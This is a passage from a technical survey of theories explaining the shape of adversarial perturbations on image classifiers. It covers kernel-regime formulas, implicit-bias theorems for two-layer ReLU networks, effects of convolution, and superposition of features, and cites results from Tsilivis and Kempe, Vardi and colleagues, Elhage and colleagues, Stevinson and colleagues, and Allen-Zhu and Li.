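Let the training set consist of two images of two pixels each, $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(1,2)$ with label $-1$, and let the network be a plain weighted sum $w^\top x$. The gradient of $w^\top x$ with respect to $w$ is $x$ itself, so the kernel is the inner product $x^\top x'$. At the end of training the exponential has vanished and

$$\mathbf{K} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \mathbf{K}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac19 \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

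The gradient of $x^\top x_i$ with respect to $x$ is $x_i$, so the input gradient is the first image minus the second, $(1,-1)$. The model correctly outputs $1$ on the first image and $-1$ on the second. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move the first image to $(1.5, 1.5)$, where the output is zero. With any larger budget, the attacker can make the output negative, which is the wrong answer.

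A hidden layer gives a different pattern from the same two images. ReLU neurons pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. For a wide two-layer ReLU network whose second layer stays fixed, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \Big(\frac12 - \frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\Big)\, x^\top x',$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the images in radians. The coefficients become about $1.10$ and $-1.10$, and the input gradient now varies from image to image. At the new image $(1,0)$ it is about $(0.58, -0.07)$, and at $(0,1)$ about $(0.07, -0.58)$, while the linear model has $(1,-1)$ everywhere. An L-infinity attacker uses only the signs and would apply the same perturbation in all these cases. An L2 attacker would use a different one each time.

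The pattern also depends on training time. Early on, $e^{-\eta \mathbf{K} t}$ is close to $I - \eta \mathbf{K} t$, so the inverse cancels and $a(t) \approx \eta t\, y$. For the linear kernel, the input gradient is then proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is the class-mean difference when the classes are equally large. Later the inverse no longer cancels, and the coefficients depend on the eigenvalues $\kappa$ of $\mathbf{K}$. For the linear kernel, $\kappa$ is large along directions in which the images vary a lot. By time $t$, training has fit a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta\kappa t}$ of the corresponding part of the labels, and the final coefficients divide that part by $\kappa$. In the two-image example, $\kappa$ is 9 along $(1,1)$, which the images share, and 1 along $(1,-1)$, in which they differ, so gradient descent fits the difference nine times more slowly than it would fit a label common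 to both.

For photographs, this predicts a pattern that starts as a smooth difference of averages and gains fine detail during training, because dividing by $\kappa$ amplifies low-variance directions, as multiplying $\mu$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ does. Tsilivis and Kempe show the loss gradient for one CIFAR-10 image after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and describe it as changing from coherent to noisy.

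### Tests on wide networks

Tsilivis and Kempe compared the formula with two-layer ReLU networks of 1,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons. The tasks were the ten MNIST digits and cars versus airplanes from CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images of each. They trained three networks per dataset from different seeds for 100,000 epochs, using the full training set for each step. During training they computed the loss gradient from both the network and the formula and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They report very strong alignment throughout training.

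They also attacked the networks with perturbations computed from the kernel, under L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. These lowered accuracy about as much as perturbations computed from the network's own weights, and accuracy on the perturbed images eventually fell to 0%. On MNIST, the gradients of networks from different seeds differed very little and clustered around the kernel's. The model-specific component is therefore small for networks of this type, and the training-free derivation works.

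Two choices in Tsilivis and Kempe's comparison helped the formula match the network. The formula leaves out the network's output before training, so they subtracted that output from the network's predictions before taking gradients. They also matched the formula's time scale to the network's by hand at epoch 1,000. An attacker who had never seen the network would have to guess how long its owner trained it, or assume that training ran to convergence.

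### The same features in seven kernels

The eigenvectors $v_k$ of $\mathbf{K}$ split the fully trained output into a sum of simpler functions, one for each eigenvalue $\kappa_k$:

$$f_\infty(x) = \sum_k f^{(k)}(x), \qquad f^{(k)}(x) = \kappa_k^{-1}\, K(x, X)^\top v_k v_k^\top y,$$

where $K(x,X)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and every training image. Tsilivis and Kempe treat each $f^{(k)}$ as a feature. They count it as useful if its sign classifies held-out images better than chance, and robust if it keeps some accuracy when FGSM attacks it alone. The input gradient is the sum of the features' gradients, so each feature contributes an identifiable part of the pattern, and one can look at the parts separately.

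Tsilivis and Kempe computed these features for seven kernels, five from fully connected architectures of increasing depth and two from convolutional ones. For a photograph of a car, each of the first five features looked much the same in all seven. The fourth seemed to follow the image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and training fits those first. Many features with smaller eigenvalues classified new images well but failed under attack and looked random to a person. These are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful non-robust features. Tsilivis and Kempe could plot them directly, whereas earlier work had inferred them from networks' behaviour.

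The architecture may still matter, because the side-by-side pictures cover only the top five features, which are the ones people can interpret, and the noise-like part of a perturbation comes from lower-ranked features. Plots of usefulness against robustness for the first 100 features also looked similar within each dataset, but two features can have the same accuracy and fragility and still be different images.

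Tsilivis and Kempe also built classifiers from only the most robust features. These classifiers gained some robustness in distinguishing cars from airplanes, but on MNIST they could not perform well without giving up robustness. Deleting the fragile features of an ordinary network therefore does not produce the recognisable gradients of an adversarially trained one.

### Where the kernel formula stops

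The formula holds while the weights stay so close to their starting values that $K$ does not change, which researchers call the lazy regime. Most networks in practical use leave this regime. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that it rotated strongly in the first epochs and then more slowly. Under ordinary training, it also grew until it was orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training. Under adversarial training, it rotated further but settled within a few epochs, and the most robust features gained weight. $K$ can still be computed for such a network after training, but only from the trained weights, so the derivation then depends on training the network.

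Even in the lazy regime, part of the perturbation comes from the random initialization. A real network's output is the formula's prediction plus the function it computed before training, and the gradient of that initial function depends only on the seed and the architecture. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) shows that a badly scaled initialization can make a lazily trained network less robust, because the network retains the non-robustness of its initial random weights. The paper studies regression with unlimited data, so a small sample cannot explain this result.

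*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their initial values are vulnerable to a single gradient step. The step's length is on the order of the image's length divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, or around 2% of the image's length for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants. The proof does not show how much of the perturbation's direction comes from the data and how much from the random seed.

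### Weights as sums of training images

When the weights do travel far, theory can sometimes still describe where they end up. A network with more weights than training images can fit the images in endlessly many ways, and gradient descent favours some of these solutions over others. This preference is its implicit bias. Take a two-layer ReLU network and train it with the logistic loss, or the similar exponential loss, until it classifies every training image correctly. If the steps are infinitely small, the direction of the weight vector approaches a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for

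$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

Gradient descent thus tends towards small weights that classify each image with a margin of at least 1, but it may not find the smallest ones.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from what these conditions imply for the weights $w_j$ of hidden neuron $j$:

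$$w_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, v_j\, s_{ij}\, x_i.$$

Here $v_j$ is the neuron's output weight, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the neuron is active on training image $i$ and 0 if it is not, and $\lambda_i \ge 0$ vanishes for images classified with more than the minimum margin. The first layer consists of weighted sums of training images. The input gradient at $x$ adds up $v_j w_j$ over the neurons active at $x$, so it has the same form:

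$$\nabla_x f(x) = \sum_i c_i(x)\, y_i\, x_i, \qquad c_i(x) = \lambda_i \sum_{j \text{ active at } x} v_j^2\, s_{ij} \ge 0.$$

Positive-class images enter with a plus sign and negative-class images with a minus sign. Only the sizes $c_i(x)$ still depend on the trained network.

How the pattern looks can depend entirely on the sizes of the coefficients that weight the training images. The weights of a linear support vector machine, for example, are a sum of training images, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient. By varying the regularisation, Tanay and Griffin got weights that ranged from a near copy of the difference between the class means to apparent noise. Deriving the pattern therefore requires conditions under which the coefficients hardly matter.

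Vardi and colleagues found such conditions. Suppose that $m$ training images of length $\sqrt d$ are nearly perpendicular to each other, with inner products of at most $p$ in absolute value and $m \le (d+1)/(3(p+1))$. Then a single perturbation,

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

changes the answer on every training image, if the attacker subtracts it from positive images and adds it to negative ones. When the classes are of similar size its length is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The direction depends on the labelled images alone, and the result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training succeeds. Under these conditions, the universal perturbation of a trained network is a dataset-only derivation, but the proof that it works relies on the architecture and the learning rule.

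An example from Vardi and colleagues shows why. It has $d$ training images, each with a different single pixel set to $\sqrt d$ and all others at zero. Half the images are positive and half negative. One possible network gives each image its own neuron, with weights $2x_i/d$ and a bias of $-1$. The neuron's input after adding the bias is 1 on its own image and $-1$ on all others, so a perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ cannot activate a second neuron. Another network halves the weights and sets the biases to zero. It gives the same outputs on all the training images with smaller weights, so it does better on the criterion that gradient descent favours. But every image is now exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons, and adding a little of every opposite-class image activates half of them together. With $d = 3{,}072$, the images have length 55. The network with biases withstands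 any perturbation shorter than 27.7, while a perturbation of length 2.83 is enough to fool the one without them.

In experiments with random points and random labels, a perturbation made by summing over the points closest to the margin changed the network's predictions on all of those points, which made up at least 92% of the training set. This held for training sets much larger than the theorem allows, and network widths from 100 to 8,000 gave almost the same result. Since the labels were random, the pattern could not help to classify new points, so it was not a useful feature as Ilyas and colleagues define one, even though it came from the training set.

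### Clusters and new images

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only the training images. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to unseen ones by assuming that the data form $k$ clusters. Each cluster has one label, a mean $\mu^{(j)}$ of length $\sqrt d$ and equal noise in all directions, and the means are nearly perpendicular. Any two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the optimality conditions then classifies new images well. Yet the perturbation

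$$z = \eta \sum_{j=1}^k y^{(j)} \mu^{(j)},$$

whose length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ when both labels have a fair share of the clusters, changes its answer on almost all of them. With 48 clusters in 3,072 dimensions this is about 8, constants aside, against a length of 55 for a cluster mean. If each class has the same number of clusters, $z$ points along the class-mean difference.

These networks are not in the lazy regime, so the result applies beyond the kernel formula. Frei and colleagues construct a two-layer network that classifies the same clusters correctly and withstands perturbations up to $\sqrt d/8$. When the clusters are tight, it also takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$ to change the label given by a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns a new image the label of the closest training image. The clusters determine the direction of $z$, but $z$ is a small adversarial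 perturbation only because gradient descent produces a network that responds to all $k$ cluster directions at every image.

Neither theorem explains the fragile networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on two faces. With two clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is of the same order as the distance between the classes, so the guaranteed perturbation is not small. Two face photographs are also far from perpendicular. Photographs generally have this problem because most have positive values at most pixels, and that alone gives any two of them a large inner product.

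### Why a perturbation contains class features

Ilyas and colleagues found by experiment that new networks can learn the true classes from perturbed images with the wrong labels. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, use implicit bias to explain why this could work. Their network has one trainable hidden layer and a fixed output layer. Its neurons are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. If the training images are close enough to perpendicular, an earlier theorem guarantees that the trained network gives the same answers as a linear classifier,

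$$f(x) = \sum_{n=1}^N \lambda_n y_n\, x_n^\top x, \qquad \frac{1}{2R_{\max}^2} < \lambda_n < \frac{3}{2\gamma^2 R_{\min}^2},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest training images. The best L2 perturbation towards a target label $y'$ is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, y'\, \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

This is again a label-weighted sum of training images, but the coefficients are now bounded. If all the images have the same length and $\gamma = 0.5$, no image is weighted more than 12 times as heavily as another. Nearly perpendicular images cannot cancel each other, so the sum retains part of each one.

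Now give each perturbed image its target label, and train a new network of the same kind on the result. Up to a positive factor, its score for an image $x$ is

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n y'_n\, x_n^\top x}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \frac{f(x)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's own coefficients. The first term comes from the photographs with their wrong labels, and the second is the original classifier, which the perturbations have carried over. If the target labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For an image that correlates weakly with all the training images, the first term is of order $d/N$ and the second of order $d/\sqrt N$, so with 10,000 training images the second is about 100 times larger, constants aside. The new network then gives the original network's answers. The exceptions are inputs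 that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

Kumano and colleagues also proved a version of their result in which the perturbations are added to random noise instead of photographs, so the network can't learn from features already in the photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture. On artificial data, networks trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified the original points with 63% accuracy in 100 dimensions and 99% in 10,000 dimensions. Networks trained on the noise without perturbations stayed at about 50%.

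The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. For images of equal norm, it requires the cosine similarity between any two of them to be at most $\gamma^3/(3N)$. Vectors that close to perpendicular are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than dimensions. CIFAR-10 can't meet this condition because it has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. The proof also limits the L2 budget to the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$, while attackers typically use budgets of order $\sqrt d$, which is more than 200 times larger for 50,000 images.

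In their follow-up paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) replace the requirement on the images with an assumption that the network's hidden layer is wide. Under that assumption, they prove that perturbations contain enough class-specific features for a network to learn from them, whatever the data distribution. The theory still covers only two-layer networks with a fixed last layer, and only two classes.

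### What convolution adds

All these derivations produce sums of training images or of kernel gradients, and none of the proofs of implicit bias involves convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Without nonlinearities, and if the image wraps around at its edges, the layer shifts each spatial wave and multiplies it by a gain that depends only on the filter and the wave's frequency. These gains multiply across layers. A wave with a gain of 1.2 per layer ends up about 18 times stronger after ten layers than one with a gain of 0.9. The input gradient passes back through the same filters, so it favours the first wave by the same factor.

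Convolution also changes which solution gradient descent prefers, even when the network can represent exactly the same functions. Consider linear networks with two layers, whose overall effect is a single weight vector $\beta$. For a fully connected network, finding the smallest weights that achieve a given margin amounts to minimising the ordinary length of $\beta$. For a convolutional network with filters as wide as the image, $\hat\beta(k)$, the amount of wave $k$ in $\beta$, is the product of the two layers' gains $\hat u(k)$ and $\hat v(k)$, and

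$$\tfrac12\sum_k \big(|\hat u(k)|^2 + |\hat v(k)|^2\big) \;\ge\; \sum_k |\hat\beta(k)|.$$

In the convolutional network, the smallest weights minimise the sum of the absolute wave amplitudes, which favours patterns made of few waves. For example, both networks can be trained with the same loss on the two-pixel image $(3,1)$ with label $+1$ and its negative with label $-1$. The fully connected network then ends up with weights proportional to $(3,1)$, and the convolutional one with weights proportional to $(1,1)$, a uniform shift in brightness.

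Tsuzuku and Sato (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions*, reasoned from the linear analysis that convolutional networks should be unusually sensitive to single Fourier waves. They confirmed this experimentally and used such waves as universal perturbations that require no access to the network's weights.

Real filters are usually only a few pixels wide, so each must respond to a broad range of frequencies, including the finest detail. Caro and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is a main reason why perturbations look fine-grained. This explanation would also fit the two-face experiment. Richardson and Weiss's comparison with a nonlinear support vector machine, which has no convolution, does not isolate the effect of the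 filters, because the two classifiers also differ in their training rule.

Caro and colleagues compared architectures more directly. Larger filters, or a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, made the perturbations much less concentrated in high frequencies, but the networks remained about as easy to fool.

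## The view that the pattern comes from many features sharing few internal dimensions

A network's architecture also limits how many features it can represent separately. A feature here is anything the network represents, such as fur or a curved edge, whether or not it predicts the class. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and the length of that list is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe the activations as a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the image. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which these researchers call superposition, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Activating one feature then partly activates others whose directions overlap with it, an unwanted effect called interference. On this view, a perturbation looks like noise because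 it consists of small changes to many features whose only connection to the target is an overlapping direction.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. With two internal dimensions and five features that were usually active, the network represented only the two most important features. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

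When feature directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, the inner product is 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the other pairs. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the output before the ReLU is $(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a slightly negative $b$ suppresses the small positive ones. Because the features are rarely active together, the interference does little harm on ordinary inputs.

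An attacker can choose inputs in which interference between features does a lot of harm. To lower the first readout as much as possible within an L2 budget $\eta$, the attacker changes the five inputs in the proportions $(-1,\ -0.31,\ 0.81,\ 0.81,\ -0.31)$. The readout falls by $1.58\,\eta$, compared with $\eta$ if the feature had a dimension to itself, and 60% of the perturbation's squared length falls on the other four features. The factor 1.58 is the square root of 2.5, the number of features per dimension. If $n$ features of equal length are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the same budget can move a readout by up to $\eta\sqrt{n/m}$.

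Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They argue that more data would not necessarily make networks less vulnerable, since superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. But they were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains, because other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

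### The best perturbation in a linear bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues extended the idea to classification. In their synthetic task, each of $K$ classes has its own group of inputs, which are mostly zero and otherwise lie between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. The network is linear and squeezes the inputs through a layer with $m < K$ dimensions:

$$h = W_e x, \qquad S_c = w_c^\top h,$$

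where $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads the score for class $c$. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, so the difference between the two scores becomes

$$S_k - S_j = (w_k - w_j)^\top h + \delta^\top W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$, and it is linear. As with any linear classifier, the best perturbation within an L2 budget is therefore parallel to the weights:

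$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The attack changes each input by the inner product of that input's direction, a column of $W_e$, with $w_k - w_j$. In the trained networks, the directions of a class's inputs were close to $w_c$, the direction that reads out the class's score. The attack therefore changes the inputs of every class whose direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, including classes that are neither the source nor the target.

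Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three classes in two dimensions, each with one input. Let $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$, and consider an attack from class 1 to class 2. If $w_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the perturbation is proportional to $(-1,\ 1,\ 0)$ and does not change the third input. If $w_3 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, it is proportional to $(-1,\ 1,\ -\sqrt2)$, and the third input changes most. The second network is also easier to fool, because the same budget shifts the difference between the scores 41% more. Both networks use the same two dimensions, so the number of dimensions is not enough to predict the pattern.

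They then ran PGD on trained networks, with five seeds for each size, and compared the successful perturbations with the formula. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger sizes. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 0.55 in the largest network.

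These cosines are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. The network is linear, so the formula is the input gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack should find it whether or not any directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

In a control with as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions for the classes, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. With two dimensions and an L2 budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. In another control, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining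 classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

### Whether the data fix the arrangement

The formula turns an arrangement of directions into a perturbation, so deriving the perturbation from the data would also require predicting the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues propose that features that are often active together end up in positions where they interfere little with each other, so correlations in the data limit the possible arrangements.

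They tested this with three kinds of training data. In the uncorrelated data, all inputs were independent. In the paired data, the inputs of two classes became active together. In the globally correlated data, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together. They trained ten networks from different seeds on each kind of data and compared the overlaps between class directions in all 45 pairs of networks. They also measured transfer, the share of attacks made on one network that fooled another.

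| Training data | Similarity of arrangements across seeds (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Transfer between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 98% |

Networks with similar arrangements of feature directions can orient them differently. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all their inner products match, so the formula gives the same perturbation. When the data have global correlations, they therefore determine nearly everything that affects the attack, and someone who knew only the correlations could in principle predict the perturbation. With uncorrelated data, the perturbation depends largely on the random seed.

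Even for the globally correlated data, Stevinson and colleagues found the arrangement by training networks. A training-free derivation would need a rule for getting from correlations to directions, and no single simple rule fits the findings so far. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to become perpendicular, lie side by side if there is too little room, and merge into one feature if there is even less. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. They found clusters of related words and circular arrangements, which the usual account of superposition did not explain. Such arrangements were more common with weight decay, a form of regularisation, so the learning rule matters as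 well as the correlations.

### Predicting attacks on image classifiers

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. Before the classification head, the last layer, which computes the class scores, they inserted a narrow layer of $m$ dimensions. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they compared two lists with one number per class:

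$$r_c = w_c^\top (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x S_c(x)^\top \delta.$$

The first list is the predicted attack profile, which uses only the weights of the head. The second gives the approximate effect of the actual perturbation on each class score. The correlation between the two lists was calculated for each successful attack, leaving out the source and target classes because their values have the expected signs in any successful attack. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the ship score and lowered the horse score.

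The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over five seeds, for an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual profile | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Consistency of overlaps across seeds | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
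| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell as the layer became wider, including in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and in MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Poor accuracy is unlikely to explain the effect, since ResNet-50 reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only two dimensions and still had a correlation of 0.80.

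Any network with so narrow a layer would produce part of the 0.89 correlation. To a first approximation, both profiles are projections of the same class directions, one onto $w_t - w_s$ and the other onto the change that the attack makes to the activations. A successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, so the activation change must lie within 90 degrees of $w_t - w_s$. If the class directions are spread evenly around a plane, an activation change at a random angle within that range would give an average correlation of about 0.64. Roughly 0.64 is therefore a fairer baseline for the 0.89 than zero.

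Predicting the profile also falls far short of predicting the perturbation. The profile consists of ten numbers that describe effects on class scores, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072. Adding any pixel pattern perpendicular to the ten class gradients leaves the actual profile unchanged, so even a perfect prediction of the profile would leave at least 3,062 dimensions of the perturbation undetermined. The prediction also starts from the weights of a trained head, not from the raw dataset.

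The consistency across seeds suggests that the data influence the overlaps. Classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, had similar directions in every run. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the networks confusing those classes, and they tested the explanation on a transformer already trained on ImageNet and a larger collection of 14 million images. After further training on CIFAR-10, the transformer was almost always right, its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly with the seed. Networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images can therefore share a set of overlaps across seeds or not, depending on what they learned before.

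The bottom row of the table limits how much of the vulnerability this mechanism can explain. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap by about 80%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, and the wider networks lost more accuracy to the attack than the narrow ones. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did follow clean accuracy, so Stevinson and colleagues take the flat row as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the networks also stayed vulnerable after most of the overlap in the head was gone. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and that they have not shown it to be necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which may be superposition in a narrow network and something else in a wide one.

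Networks can compress their features into few dimensions even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384-dimensional activations at increasing levels of weight decay. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Some classifiers also have fewer dimensions than classes by design. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 512 dimensions. This makes interference between classes unavoidable, but the profiles do not cover the features in earlier layers, which have no known labels.

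### Whether robust networks have less superposition

Gorton and Lewis make the strongest claim for superposition, that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If it is, changing the amount of superposition should change robustness, and making a network robust should reduce superposition. They tested the first prediction by training 30 networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varying how often each feature was active in the data, from 100% to 10% of the time. Networks trained on sparser data represented more features per dimension and were more vulnerable. With the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

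To test the other prediction, Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained the same kind of network. These networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. Some were more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, and vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. This agrees with the three-class example, in which the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

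The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, which should be harder when there is more superposition. They trained autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had undergone adversarial training on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The more robust the network, the lower the autoencoder's error for a given number of active directions. They also counted active directions on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 directions on average, an image perturbed by PGD 351, and one perturbed by FGSM 128.

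The autoencoder's error may reflect other differences between the networks, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none that would lower it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many features a layer effectively uses and reports a less uniform result. Adversarial training raised this number up to twofold in two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late ones. This estimate also relies on autoencoders, and it need not change in step with the autoencoder's error. But if superposition were the main cause, a robust network should not use several times as many features in the same layer.

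Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition. They could change it in synthetic networks, but even there their results describe how vulnerable a network is and do not predict the pattern that fools it.

Superposition and useful non-robust features may be parts of the same explanation, in which the data supplies fragile features and the network packs them together. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested for this link in a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features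 at two of those levels. The design made this outcome likely, because the attack's budget, 10% of the average input length, was roughly 1, while a weak feature's value could never exceed 0.2. The network's task was also to reconstruct the input, so none of the features predicted a class.

### Dense mixtures without superposition

A network can spread traces of many features through its weights even when it has room for all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved this for data in which each input is a sparse combination of features:

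$$x = Mz + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(w^{*\top} z).$$

The columns $M_j$ are the feature directions, $z$ gives the strength of each feature, $\xi$ is noise, and $w^*$ determines how each feature counts towards one class or the other. Only about $q$ of the $d$ features are active in each input. There are as many features as input dimensions, and the feature directions are perpendicular, so overlap between features cannot explain what follows.

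Allen-Zhu and Li trained a two-layer ReLU network on such data by gradient descent. They proved that many of its neurons each come to specialise in one feature but also pick up a little of all the others. Up to scale, and ignoring small factors, the weights of such a neuron are

$$w_i \approx M_j + c\,\frac{q}{d} \sum_{j' \ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'},$$

where $c$ is a constant. They call the sum a dense mixture. An ordinary input contains few features and so barely overlaps with it. A perturbation along the mixture adds a little of every feature, and for its length it moves the neuron's input about $\sqrt d$ times as much as an ordinary input does through the mixture, which would be a factor of about 55 for 3,072 dimensions.

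The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent adds to a neuron's weights a weighted average of the inputs times their labels. The component of this average along $Mw^*$ is an average of $y\,w^{*\top}z$, which is never negative because $y$ is the sign of $w^{*\top}z$. So every step pushes the weights slightly in the same direction. Ordinary training does little to undo this, because the mixture hardly affects predictions on clean inputs.

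The perturbation that fools the trained network is

$$\delta = -\tau\, y\, \frac{Mw^*}{\|Mw^*\|},$$

where $\tau$ is its length. Nothing in this formula comes from the trained weights. As the dimension grows, it fools the network on almost all inputs, whatever the random start and however many training examples there are, so it also transfers between networks trained separately on such data. If all entries of $w^*$ have the same size and all features are equally common and equally strong, the class-mean difference points along $Mw^*$. In that case, anyone with enough labelled inputs could compute the perturbation by subtracting one average from another. As in the theorems of Vardi and colleagues, the proof that it works depends on gradient descent. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a similar bias in which each hidden neuron learns a weighted average of useful features.

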